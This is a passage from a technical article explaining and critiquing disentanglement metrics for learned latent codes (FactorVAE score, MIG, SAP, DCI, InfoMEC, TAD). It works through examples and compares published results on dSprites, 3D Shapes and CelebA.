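1. Encode a large sample of images and record each coordinate's standard deviation. Drop the coordinates that the model doesn't use.
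2. Pick a factor and a value for it, then draw a batch of images that all share that value and vary at random in everything else.
3. Encode the batch, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation from step 1, and compute its variance within the batch.
4. Find the coordinate with the lowest variance. That coordinate and the fixed factor make one vote.
5. Collect several hundred votes in a table, where $V_{jk}$ counts how often coordinate $j$ had the lowest variance while factor $k$ was fixed.
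6. Assign each coordinate to the factor with the most votes in its row, $C(j) = \arg\max_k V_{jk}$.
7. Draw new votes and report how often the assigned factor is the one that was fixed.

Kim and Mnih used 800 votes, each based on 100 images, which took a few seconds. Step 7 uses separate test votes, as in *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018), which uses another 800.

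Return to the pictures of the ball, this time with an encoder that has four coordinates. We draw 100 balls of the same size, with random colours and positions. The variances of $z_1$ to $z_4$, after scaling, are 0.05, 0.98, 1.03 and 0.91. The lowest belongs to $z_1$, so this batch adds one vote to the cell for $z_1$ and size. After 100 batches for each factor, the table might look like this:

| Coordinate | Size fixed | Colour fixed | Position fixed | Assigned factor |
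|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 97 | 0 | 4 | Size |
| $z_2$ | 1 | 52 | 6 | Colour |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 46 | 5 | Colour |
| $z_4$ | 2 | 2 | 85 | Position |

The assignments agree with 97 + 52 + 46 + 85 = 280 of the 300 votes, or 93%. A new set of votes should give a similar figure. Guessing would get 33%, or $1/K$ in general, regardless of the number of coordinates.

This procedure no longer gives a model credit for a factor it ignores. In the model that ignored position, fixing the position has no effect on either coordinate, so the position votes split at random between $z_1$ and $z_2$. The majority vote still assigns $z_1$ to size and $z_2$ to colour, so every position vote counts as an error and the score is 67%. In general, a model that separates $m$ of $K$ factors and ignores the rest scores about $m/K$.

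On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's best average FactorVAE score was 0.82 for the FactorVAE model and 0.73 for β-VAE. The dataset has five factors, including shape, which their models struggled to capture. A model that separated the other four factors and ignored shape would score about 0.80. Across their models, the correlation between the FactorVAE and β-VAE scores was only 0.40.

### Where the FactorVAE score fails

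In the vote table, $z_2$ and $z_3$ both encode colour. When colour is fixed, both stop varying, and small random differences in the batch determine which one gets the vote. Both rows predict "colour", so the duplication doesn't lower the score. A model that spread colour over five coordinates could score just as well. The score therefore measures whether each coordinate encodes a single factor, but doesn't penalise splitting a factor across several coordinates.

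The β-VAE score has the same fault. Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs and found one in which two coordinates rotated the shape in opposite directions. The model also mixed the two position factors, and only scale looked cleanly separated. It still scored better than 75% of the models on the β-VAE metric, but better than only 26% on MIG, which subtracts the information in the second-best coordinate.

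Coordinates that receive no votes don't affect the FactorVAE score either. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that a factor needs only one coordinate that responds mainly to it. If we took a model with three clean coordinates and added six that each mixed all the factors equally, the score would stay at 100%. We therefore can't infer what $z_7$ encodes from the model's score, but we can check its row in the vote table if it has any votes.

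Even a coordinate that wins its votes may be badly mixed, because the score uses only the order of the variances. Take two independent factors $a$ and $b$, each with a standard normal distribution, and rotate them by 40 degrees:

$$z_1 = a\cos 40^\circ + b\sin 40^\circ, \qquad z_2 = -a\sin 40^\circ + b\cos 40^\circ.$$

About 59% of the variance of $z_1$ comes from $a$ and 41% from $b$. When $a$ is fixed, only $b$ still varies, so the variance of $z_1$ falls to 0.41 and that of $z_2$ to 0.59. The vote therefore always goes to $z_1$ when $a$ is fixed, and to $z_2$ when $b$ is fixed. The FactorVAE and β-VAE scores are both 100%, although neither coordinate is close to encoding a single factor. Both scores fall to chance only when the rotation reaches 45 degrees. Chen and colleagues credit the FactorVAE score with detecting whether factors line up with coordinates, but this example shows that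 it can miss a large misalignment. *Enriching Disentanglement* also reports a FactorVAE score of 0.83 for an artificial encoder labelled "entanglement".

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation allows a fair comparison between coordinates with different scales, but it also magnifies very small movements in inactive ones. If the mean of an inactive coordinate shifted by a thousandth of a unit as the ball moved, the scaled version would look like an excellent position coordinate, even though the decoder couldn't use it. Kim and Mnih therefore remove coordinates that have collapsed to the prior before counting votes.

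This requires a cutoff. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) drops coordinates whose means have a variance below 0.05. Coordinates just below the cutoff are ignored, while those just above it count as much as any other. In a stump test, the same rule could discard a useful coordinate when the attribute is rare. For example, if one face in sixteen wears glasses, and a coordinate is 0.9 higher for those faces and otherwise constant, its variance is 0.047, so the rule would discard it even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

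Kim and Mnih found their FactorVAE score much less sensitive to its settings than the β-VAE score, though they checked this on a single trained model. Researchers still use the FactorVAE score, but it no longer separates the best methods on 3D Shapes. In *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (Sumba, Balsells-Rodas and Li, 2026), two of the diffusion models compared on that dataset score 0.998 and 0.999. The same two models score 0.762 and 0.952 on DCI disentanglement, which measures how far each coordinate matters for predicting only one factor.

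### Why neither score works as designed on CelebA

Both procedures need sets of images that share one factor while all the others vary freely. Picking CelebA photographs by label doesn't provide them. Among a hundred faces labelled as not male, hardly any have beards, so a coordinate for facial hair would barely vary, and neither would any coordinate for gender. If the facial-hair coordinate had the lower variance, it would get the vote for Male. Kim and Mnih say that their score is unsuitable for data whose factors depend on each other, and that fixing a factor may be impossible when a dataset lacks some combinations of factor values.

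Higgins and colleagues suggested using their score to choose $\beta$ whenever labels exist for at least a small subset of the factors. But their procedure also assumes a simulator and a balanced distribution of factors, and CelebA has neither.

Rare yes/no attributes add to the difficulty. If one face in sixteen wears glasses, two random faces match on glasses 88% of the time, so requiring every pair to match barely changes the average differences unless some coordinate encodes little besides glasses. The FactorVAE score is also limited when attributes outnumber coordinates, because the majority vote assigns each coordinate to only one attribute. With ten coordinates and 40 attributes, the score can't exceed 25%, even if the model encodes all 40 perfectly.

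Kumar and colleagues nevertheless computed the β-VAE score on CelebA, using pairs of photographs that shared a label. Their six models scored between 6.4% and 14.8%, compared with 80.7% to 98.7% on dSprites. With all 40 attributes, guessing would score 2.5%, so the codes contained some usable information. But the low scores could come from poor models, from correlated attributes or from pairs that would have shared the label anyway. The ranking is also doubtful, because β-VAE with $\beta = 32$ came last of the six on this score but second on Kumar and colleagues' own score, which compares the best coordinate for each attribute with the second best.

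*Relevance Factor VAE* proposes the reverse design, varying one factor while fixing all the others, and its results agreed better with visual inspection of the models. This doesn't help on CelebA, because it would require photographs that are identical except for one attribute, such as glasses.

### What the stump test measures instead

*Measuring Disentanglement* classes the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores as "intervention-based" because they compare groups of images in which one factor is held constant. The stump test needs only a label for each image and works with whatever combinations of labels occur in the data. *Learning Generative Factors of EEG Data with Variational auto-encoders* (2022), a study of brain recordings, used MIG and the score by Kumar and colleagues because they have the same advantage of not requiring full control over how the data are generated.

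The two approaches also measure different things, so a coordinate can do well on one test and badly on the other. Holding a factor fixed shows whether a coordinate depends on that factor and how much it still varies for other reasons. A stump shows how well someone could predict an attribute from the coordinate.

A coordinate equal to the cosine of a heart's rotation angle depends only on rotation, so it is constant when rotation is fixed and gets every rotation vote. But it takes the same values for hearts that lean left as for hearts that lean right, so a stump predicting the direction of the lean from it has zero information gain, and finer bins wouldn't help. For the attribute "upside down", a stump on the same coordinate is perfect, because the cosine is negative exactly when the heart points more down than up.

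The opposite can happen with a coordinate for age that predicts glasses only because older people wear them more often. The stump test would credit it with tracking glasses. With a program that could draw faces of any age with or without glasses, an experimenter could fix the glasses and see that the coordinate varied as much as before, but the stump test on photographs does not allow this check.

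Information gain gives a separate result, in bits, for each coordinate and attribute, and it works even if nobody has listed all the factors behind the images. An experimenter can compute both information gain and the disentanglement scores on dSprites or 3D Shapes. The factors in these datasets are independent by construction, so if a stump predicts size from $z_1$, this cannot be because size is correlated with position or colour.

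## How do scores built on a table of latents and factors work?

Most later disentanglement scores start from a table like the one the stump test produces, with one row per coordinate and one column per attribute. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) calls this table a "matrix of informativeness". The scores differ in what goes into the cells and in how they reduce the cells to one number.

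Here is an invented table of normalised gains for a model with three coordinates:

| Coordinate | Smiling | Male |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| $z_2$ | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| $z_3$ | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the Smiling column, $z_1$ has a much higher gain than the other latents, but its gain for Male is almost as high. It therefore counts as a good smile coordinate if a score compares the cells in a column, but not if the score compares the cells in a row.

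### One coordinate per factor, or one factor per coordinate?

Comparing the cells in a column shows whether only one coordinate tracks a factor. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call this compactness, and Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, call it completeness. Comparing the cells in a row shows whether a coordinate tracks only one factor. Ridgeway and Mozer call this modularity, and Eastwood and Williams call it disentanglement, so "disentanglement" in a table of results may mean only this property.

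A model can have either property without the other. If one coordinate encodes both smiling and gender and the rest encode nothing, each attribute has one coordinate that clearly tracks it best, but both attributes share that coordinate. If two coordinates encode the sine and cosine of one angle, each coordinate encodes only one factor, but that factor is split between them.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, point out that a model with more active coordinates than factors can't have both one factor per active coordinate and one active coordinate per factor. They prioritise the first property, modularity, as does *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024). One practical reason, given in *Measuring Disentanglement*, is that many factors can't be represented by a single number. A light source, for example, has a position,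 a colour and an intensity.

Modularity is also the more relevant property for a claim about a single coordinate. Calling $z_1$ "the smile coordinate" is misleading if it also varies with gender, whereas a second smile coordinate elsewhere in the code doesn't change what $z_1$ encodes.

### MIG and SAP: the gap between the top two coordinates

The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues fills the cells with mutual information. For each factor $v_k$, it subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, divides by the factor's entropy, and averages over the $K$ factors:

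$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two most informative coordinates for that factor. Chen and colleagues subtract the second coordinate's mutual information with the factor for two reasons. First, if a model mixes its factors across coordinates, several coordinates will be fairly informative about each factor, and the gap will be small. Second, if one coordinate already captures a factor reliably, no other coordinate needs to encode it.

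If we use the gains in the invented table as the cells, the gap is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for Smiling and 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03 for Male, so MIG is 0.14. The score is low because the two largest gains for Male are nearly equal. MIG does not penalise $z_1$ for having the largest gain for both attributes.

A model can get a perfect MIG without separating the attributes at all. Suppose the range of one coordinate divides into four bands, one for each combination of smiling or not and male or not, and the other coordinates carry no information. That one coordinate determines both attributes, so MIG is 1. A variant called JEMMIG adds a penalty for encoding several attributes in one coordinate, and another, MIG-sup, takes the gap along each row instead. In the invented table, the row gaps are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, which average 0.08.

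The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score of Kumar and colleagues takes the same gap as MIG but fills the cells with prediction scores:

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_{(1)k} - S_{(2)k}\big).$$

For a yes/no attribute, $S_{jk}$ is the balanced accuracy of the threshold rule described earlier. For a continuous factor, it is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit, the share of the factor's variance that the line explains. An active but useless coordinate has a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so SAP on yes/no attributes can't go much above 0.5 when at least two coordinates are active. Later implementations use other predictors. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) describes one that fits a linear support vector machine to 10,000 training points and tests it on 5,000.

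Models with similar β-VAE scores can have very different SAP scores. On dSprites, three versions of Kumar and colleagues' VAE had β-VAE scores between 95.3% and 98.7%, but SAP scores of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.53. Kumar and colleagues caution that a low SAP score doesn't rule out good disentanglement, because two coordinates may both follow one factor and ignore all the others. They suggest grouping correlated coordinates before computing the gap.

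### Modularity and DCI: what else a coordinate carries

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score works along the rows. For each coordinate, it finds the factor $k^*$ with the highest mutual information and compares the other factors with it:

$$\text{Mod}_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*} I(z_j;v_k)^2}{(K-1)\,I(z_j;v_{k^*})^2}.$$

The final score is the plain average over coordinates. With the invented gains as the cells in the table, $z_1$ scores 0.13, $z_2$ scores 0.96 and $z_3$ scores 0.56, for an average of 0.55. The average weights $z_3$ and $z_1$ equally, although $z_3$ carries almost no information about either attribute.

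Eastwood and Williams's DCI weights the coordinates by how much they matter. Its three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, come from one procedure:

1. For each factor, train a model to predict it from all the coordinates together.
2. Record how much the model relies on each coordinate. These importances $R_{jk}$ fill the table.
3. Turn each row into shares, $P_{jk} = R_{jk}/\sum_{k'} R_{jk'}$, and compute $D_j = 1 + \sum_k P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}$. This is 1 if the coordinate matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.
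4. Average the $D_j$, weighting each coordinate by its share of all the importance in the table. The result is disentanglement.
5. Do the same with the columns, using logarithms to the base of the number of coordinates, and average over the factors. The result is completeness.
6. Report the prediction error as informativeness.

If we treat the invented gains as importances, the shares of $z_1$ are 52% and 48%, so $D_1$ is 0.001. The shares of $z_2$ are 17% and 83%, so $D_2$ is 0.35, and $D_3$ is 0.03. The three coordinates have weights of 62%, 32% and 5%, so the disentanglement score is 0.115. The score is low because $z_1$, which has the most weight, is divided almost equally between the two attributes.

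Real DCI importances can differ a lot from stump gains because the predictor is given all the coordinates at once. In the earlier example, where a face wears glasses exactly when $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign, every stump gain is zero, but a predictor with deep enough decision trees could use both coordinates and give them high importance. This helps to find information that no single coordinate has, but a high DCI importance therefore doesn't show that a coordinate predicts the attribute on its own.

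### InfoMEC: shares instead of gaps

Hsu and colleagues designed InfoMEC to keep the simple pairwise table without MIG's reliance on the top two values. The name stands for three scores, for modularity, explicitness and compactness. The cells $N_{jk}$ contain mutual information divided by the factor's entropy. For modularity, InfoM takes the largest cell in each row as a share of the row's total, averages these shares over the $J$ active coordinates, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

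$$\text{InfoM} = \left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\max_k N_{jk}}{\sum_k N_{jk}} - \frac{1}{K}\right)\Big/\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

InfoC, which measures compactness, does the same with the columns. Using a share instead of a gap helps when a factor has many copies. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, MIG and SAP were both 0 for a code with two copies of each factor and for a code with four, though the second is less compact. The largest entry's share of its column would fall from a half to a quarter between the two codes.

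The next table applies these scores to the invented gains, except for SAP, which needs its own kind of cells.

| Score | What it asks for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | One coordinate per factor | 0.14 |
| SAP | One coordinate per factor | – |
| DCI completeness | One coordinate per factor | 0.33 |
| InfoC | One coordinate per factor | 0.48 |
| MIG-sup | One factor per coordinate | 0.08 |
| DCI disentanglement | One factor per coordinate | 0.12 |
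| InfoM | One factor per coordinate | 0.30 |
| Modularity | One factor per coordinate | 0.55 |

All four row scores are computed from the same six numbers and are meant to measure the same property, yet they range from 0.08 to 0.55. A value from one score therefore can't be compared with a value from another.

Most of the row scores also depend on how many attributes are in the table. If a coordinate carries equal information about Smiling and Male, and the table has only those two columns, all four of its row scores are 0. If CelebA's other 38 attributes are added, and the coordinate carries no information about any of them, its modularity rises to 0.97, its DCI disentanglement to 0.81 and its InfoM to 0.49, while its MIG-sup stays at 0. The coordinate still mixes Smiling and Male as much as before. A high average over 40 attributes can therefore hide a coordinate that mixes two of them.

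Rankings can also change with the choice of score. On 3D Shapes, Hsu and colleagues measured an InfoM of 0.72 for an autoencoder with discrete codes and 0.59 for a β-VAE, but the β-VAE scored higher on DCI disentanglement, 0.61 to 0.40. Across all their results, the rank correlation between the two families of scores was 0.80 for modularity and 0.59 for compactness.

### Explicitness and size

The row and column scores compare cells with one another, so they are a poor measure of how much information the whole code contains or how easy it is to extract. A model could have one coordinate per factor that tracks only that factor but is very noisy, or it could contain all the information in a form that is hard to extract.

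Explicitness measures how well a simple classifier can recover a factor from the whole code. Ridgeway and Mozer use a classifier such as logistic regression and report its AUROC. On a dataset of video-game characters, they found that raising β in a β-VAE improved modularity but worsened explicitness, a trade-off that a single combined score would hide.

InfoE, the explicitness part of InfoMEC, is the share of each factor's uncertainty that the best linear model removes using all the coordinates. For a yes/no attribute, it is on the same scale as the normalised gain of a stump, so the two can be compared directly. When the glasses label depends on the sum of ten coordinates, InfoE is 1 but the best stump's normalised gain is only 0.03. Hsu and colleagues found a similar contrast in an ordinary autoencoder on 3D Shapes, which had an InfoE of 0.98 but an InfoM of only 0.41. Weighted sums of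 its coordinates could recover the factors almost completely, though the individual coordinates mixed them.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, add explicitness and size to the three DCI scores, and they define explicitness differently. They train a series of predictors, or probes, of increasing capacity, for example decision trees of increasing depth, and plot the prediction loss against capacity. Explicitness is

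$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell^*)},$$

where $A$ is the area between the curve and the lowest loss it reaches, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell_b$ is the loss of a baseline that ignores the code, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. If the simplest probe already does as well as any other, $E$ is 1. If the loss falls in a straight line from $\ell_b$ to $\ell^*$ as capacity grows, $E$ is 0.

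Explicitness measures how easy the information is to use, separately from how much of it there is. A noisy copy of the factors can be highly explicit, because a simple probe extracts the information that survives the noise, but its informativeness is limited. A linear mixture that spreads every factor equally over every coordinate allows perfect linear prediction of the factors but has a disentanglement score of 0.

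Size is the number of factors divided by the number of coordinates. Eastwood and colleagues added it because larger codes tend to do better on the other two measures. They trained autoencoders on MPI3D, a set of pictures of a real robot arm that vary in seven factors. With 5 coordinates, informativeness was 0.75 and explicitness 0.74. With 500 coordinates, these rose to 1.0 and 0.93, but size fell to 0.01, and someone looking for one coordinate per factor would have to search all 500.

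### Which choices change the result?

*Measuring Disentanglement* shows how binning can underestimate mutual information even when every factor has a perfect coordinate of its own. If the coordinate follows its factor along a steep curve, bins of equal width put most images in the middle few bins, and the estimated information falls. Bins with equal numbers of images avoid this because they depend only on the order of the values, as a decision stump does.

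Extra bins increase the measured information by chance. Most of this increase cancels out in MIG's subtraction, but in a row score it makes unrelated attributes look relevant. Hsu and colleagues found that the binning strategy drastically changed InfoM and InfoC for three models. They instead use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring codes. Its only setting, the number of neighbours, had little effect on the scores.

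Eastwood and Williams computed DCI with two predictors on the same codes, taken from pictures of a teapot that varied in five factors. The predictors were lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and a random forest, an average of many decision trees.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
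| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With lasso, InfoGAN has a clear lead in disentanglement and the lowest prediction error. With the forest, it barely leads β-VAE in disentanglement, and both VAEs predict the factors better. The forest can make better use of curved relationships than a linear model can, such as when a sine and cosine together encode the teapot's angle.

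Lasso also handles duplicated factors poorly. It can predict a factor from one copy and ignore the others, so in *Measuring Disentanglement* it gave a perfect completeness score to codes with two and four copies of every factor. The random forest gave them 0.7 and 0.4 respectively. But random forests need tuning. Hsu and colleagues found that DCI was highly sensitive to maximum tree depth, and that choosing the depth without checking prediction accuracy on held-out data can easily inflate the disentanglement and completeness scores.

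Dividing each cell by the attribute's entropy to normalise it can change a coordinate's modularity. Suppose half the faces smile, one in sixteen wears glasses, and a coordinate removes 30% of the uncertainty about each attribute. The information gain is 0.30 bits for Smiling but only 0.10 bits for Eyeglasses. The coordinate's modularity is 0.89 if the cells are in bits, as in the original formula, but 0 if they are normalised. For attributes as unequal in frequency as CelebA's, the normalised version is a better guide to whether a coordinate mixes them.

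DCI involves a similar choice. DCI-ES scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, so a factor that is hard to predict counts as much as an easy one. This scaling lowers the invented table's disentanglement from 0.115 to 0.090.

For a VAE, a score can use a coordinate's mean alone or the encoder's whole distribution. Suppose a coordinate's mean is 0.1 for every smiling face and −0.1 for every other face, half the faces smile, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. The mean carries the full 1 bit about smiling, but a noisy sample carries only about 0.007 bits. Chen and colleagues compute MIG from the whole distribution, so they would count this coordinate as carrying almost no information about smiling. The decoder receives a sample, so a score based on samples measures the information that reaches it, while a score based on the mean measures what the encoder has detected.

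Like the FactorVAE score, InfoMEC needs a cutoff for inactive coordinates. It drops a continuous coordinate if its range is less than a twentieth of the widest coordinate's range. For a β-VAE trained on rendered pictures of a room, this raised InfoM from 0.47 to 0.71 and InfoC from 0.51 to 0.70. Hsu and colleagues justify the cutoff by showing that changing the dropped coordinates has no visible effect on the decoded images. Still, such a large increase is a good reason to report the cutoff with the score.

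### How do researchers compute these scores now?

Papers from 2026 still use MIG and DCI, usually with trees and bins. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, a study of autoencoders with diffusion decoders, fits gradient-boosted trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to 10,000 training images and tests them on 5,000. It computes MIG from 10,000 images. Its "DCI" column contains only the disentanglement part, which does not penalise spreading a factor over several coordinates.

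On 3D Shapes, their full method averaged 0.926 on DCI, 0.991 on the FactorVAE score and 0.353 on MIG over ten training runs. The model had ten coordinates for six factors, so duplicated factors could explain part of the gap between MIG and the other two scores, since duplicates lower only MIG. Which method ranks higher also depends on the score. A simpler version, which changed only the weighting of the baseline's training loss, had a higher MIG (0.399) but a lower FactorVAE score (0.971).

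In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the scores beyond image attributes, to a model that learns to describe the change between two frames of video, such as a robot arm moving, without being told what the robot did. The scores compare the model's codes with seven recorded quantities, six for the arm's movement and one for its gripper. The paper describes the scores as "label-free", but this refers only to the training. They are computed from 5,000 transitions between frames, using 20 bins with equal numbers of examples and 500 boosted trees with a maximum depth of 6.

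GDLAM divides its code into four groups of coordinates, and each group becomes one row of the table used to compute modularity. It scores 0.86, against 0.58 for the best of the five older models, but Yang and colleagues treat the entire code of each older model as a single group. A table with one row can score well only if the whole code is informative about little besides one of the seven quantities, and such a code would describe the movement poorly. Part of GDLAM's lead therefore comes from how the researchers grouped the coordinates. A score of 0.86 also doesn't mean that each group carries only one quantity, since a group that carried two of the seven equally and none of the others would score 0.83.

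## What do single-coordinate tests find on CelebA and similar data?

In models trained on CelebA without labels, a labelled attribute seldom has a coordinate of its own. In most published measurements, the best coordinate for an attribute is only slightly more informative than the second best. This gap varies a lot between attributes, and the same kind of model can score very differently in different papers.

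### How far ahead is the best coordinate?

*Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (Do and Tran, 2019) scored β-VAE, FactorVAE and an adversarial autoencoder on CelebA, one attribute at a time. The adversarial autoencoder adds no noise to its codes and uses a second network to push their overall distribution towards the prior. Each model had 65 coordinates and a penalty weight of 50.

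Do and Tran's first score, RMIG (robust mutual information gap), computes the same gap as MIG for each attribute but estimates the information differently. They say MIG's estimate holds only for toy datasets, where the experimenter knows exactly how the factors generate the images. RMIG works on any labelled dataset. It pairs each photograph's label with the encoder's noisy distribution for that photograph, and sorts the values of each coordinate into 100 equal bins between −4 and 4.

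The table gives the normalised gaps for six attributes.

| Attribute | FactorVAE | β-VAE | Adversarial autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 0.174 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Smiling | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Black Hair | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Goatee | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| Male | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

Even the largest gap is modest. FactorVAE's best coordinate carries 0.11 bits more about Bangs than the runner-up does, out of an entropy of 0.61 bits. For Eyeglasses, the gap is 0.014 bits out of 0.35. On dSprites, the same kind of model had gaps of 0.71 to 0.73 for scale and the two positions, so the score itself doesn't explain the low numbers on CelebA. Do and Tran conclude that all three models do poorly on CelebA. Their table has one figure per model and attribute, with no spread over training runs, so differences in the third decimal place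 mean little.

A small gap can mean that no coordinate detects the attribute or that several detect it about equally well, and RMIG doesn't distinguish between the two. The second seems more likely for Male, since hair length, beards and make-up all help to predict it. Do and Tran similarly argue that because men usually have beards and short hair, it is very hard to match independent coordinates to all the labelled factors at once.

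Their second score, JEMMIG, also checks whether the best coordinate carries anything besides the attribute:

$$\text{JEMMIG}(y) = H(z_{(1)},y) - I(z_{(1)};y) + I(z_{(2)};y).$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the best coordinate for the attribute and $z_{(2)}$ is the second best. The first term is the joint entropy of the best coordinate and the attribute, which grows when the coordinate also encodes other information. Lower scores are better. Dividing by the largest possible value, $H(y) + \log(\text{number of bins})$, puts the score between 0 and 1. FactorVAE scored 0.60 to 0.69 on the six attributes, and the other two models scored 0.84 to 0.87.

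A large part of FactorVAE's apparent advantage here, which is much clearer than on RMIG, has little to do with the attributes. A continuous coordinate spread over 100 bins has high entropy whatever it encodes. A coordinate with a standard normal distribution would have a JEMMIG of about 0.88 if it carried no information about Smiling, and still 0.61 if it determined Smiling perfectly. FactorVAE scored 0.615 on Smiling with a gap of less than a tenth of the attribute's entropy, which is possible because its coordinate had a narrower distribution and so filled fewer bins. On Male, its gap is smaller than β-VAE's, yet its JEMMIG is far better (0.69 against 0.87). RMIG is therefore easier to interpret for yes/no attributes.

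On dSprites, Do and Tran found that RMIG rose with the number of bins and levelled off above 200, while JEMMIG kept rising. The models' ranking stayed the same.

### TAD: adding up the leads

A second set of measurements on CelebA uses AUROC instead of mutual information. Yeats, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NashAE*, introduced the Total AUROC Difference (TAD), which they compute as follows:

1. For each attribute, find how much of its entropy disappears once any single other attribute is known. Drop the attribute if the answer is more than 20%. This removes Male, Wearing Lipstick and Wearing Earrings, among others.
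2. Compute the AUROC of every coordinate, used alone, as a detector of each remaining attribute. Try both directions and keep the higher result, so the minimum is 0.5.
3. Drop any attribute whose best coordinate has an AUROC below 0.75. The others count as captured.
4. For each captured attribute, subtract the second-highest AUROC from the highest.
5. Add up these differences.

TAD is a sum, so it can rise because the model captures more attributes or because the leads get wider. One attribute can add at most 0.5.

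The 0.75 cut-off is fairly low. Suppose a coordinate's values form two bell curves of equal width, one for faces with the attribute and one for faces without it. At an AUROC of 0.75, the best stump classifies 68% of a balanced set correctly, and its information gain is about 0.10 bits out of a possible 1.

NashAE, the model in the same paper, adds an adversarial goal to an ordinary autoencoder. For each coordinate, a small network is trained to predict its value from all the others, while the encoder is trained to make these predictions fail. A weight $\lambda$ balances the encoder's adversarial goal against good reconstruction. With $\lambda = 0$, the predictions explained on average 52% of a coordinate's variance on CelebA, so the 32 coordinates shared a lot of information. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they explained only 4%, and the model used only 22 of the coordinates.

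The next table gives averages over three training runs. The last column is the first divided by the second. β-TCVAE is Chen and colleagues' model, and its penalty is equivalent to FactorVAE's.

| Model | TAD | Attributes captured | Lead per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder (NashAE, $\lambda=0$) | 0.235 | 5.33 | 0.04 |
| NashAE, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.543 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary VAE ($\beta=1$) | 0.158 | 3.67 | 0.04 |
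| β-VAE, $\beta=100$ | 0.351 | 2.33 | 0.15 |
| β-TCVAE, $\beta=15$ | 0.446 | 4.33 | 0.10 |
| FactorVAE, weight 15 | 0.285 | 3 | 0.10 |

The ordinary autoencoder captured the most attributes, slightly more than NashAE at its best setting. So NashAE's higher TAD comes entirely from wider leads, as one would expect if training removed duplicates. β-VAE had the widest leads, but the number of attributes it captured fell from 3.67 at $\beta = 1$ to 2 at $\beta = 250$. This fits the earlier warning that a high $\beta$ can drop details from the code. No model captured more than about five of CelebA's 40 attributes, though the independence rule had already excluded some of them.

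Yeats and colleagues also varied the best coordinates for Bangs, Blond Hair and Male and decoded the results. With the disentangling methods, the labelled attribute changed in the images. With the ordinary autoencoder and VAE, the link between coordinate and attribute was much weaker, and varying the best coordinate sometimes changed nothing meaningful or produced odd artefacts. They hypothesize that several coordinates share the same information, so changing one alone either has little effect or produces a combination that the decoder was never trained on. A coordinate can therefore pass the AUROC test and still be useless for controlling the attribute.

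### Entropy-ordered flows

The highest TAD in these papers comes from a different kind of model, a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network, so its code has as many coordinates as the image has pixel values and loses no information. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained flows on CelebA photographs shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 2,352 coordinates.

Ordinary training gives the flow no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over a rotated version of it. Galperin and Köthe therefore add a penalty. Let $J_i$ be the change in the image when coordinate $i$ moves slightly, and $|J|$ the volume of the box that has all these changes as its edges. The penalty is

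$$\sum_i \log\lVert J_i\rVert - \log|J|.$$

A box with edges of fixed length has the largest volume when the edges meet at right angles, so the penalty is zero exactly when each coordinate changes the image in a direction perpendicular to all the others. After training, the coordinates are sorted by how much the images vary along each one, and the result is called an entropy-ordered flow. Principal component analysis (PCA) sorts its straight-line directions in a similar way.

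The TAD scores were computed on 10,000 validation photographs, using 32 coordinates for each VAE and all 2,352 for the flows and PCA. The stable coordinates in the last column are those that recur when a model is retrained with a different random seed.

| Model | TAD | Stable coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, penalty weight 0.1 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 25 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, penalty weight 1 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 121 |
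| FactorVAE | 0.72 ± 0.12 | 16 |
| PCA | 0.52 | 653 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 10 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 10 |
| Flow without the penalty | 0.00 | 0 |

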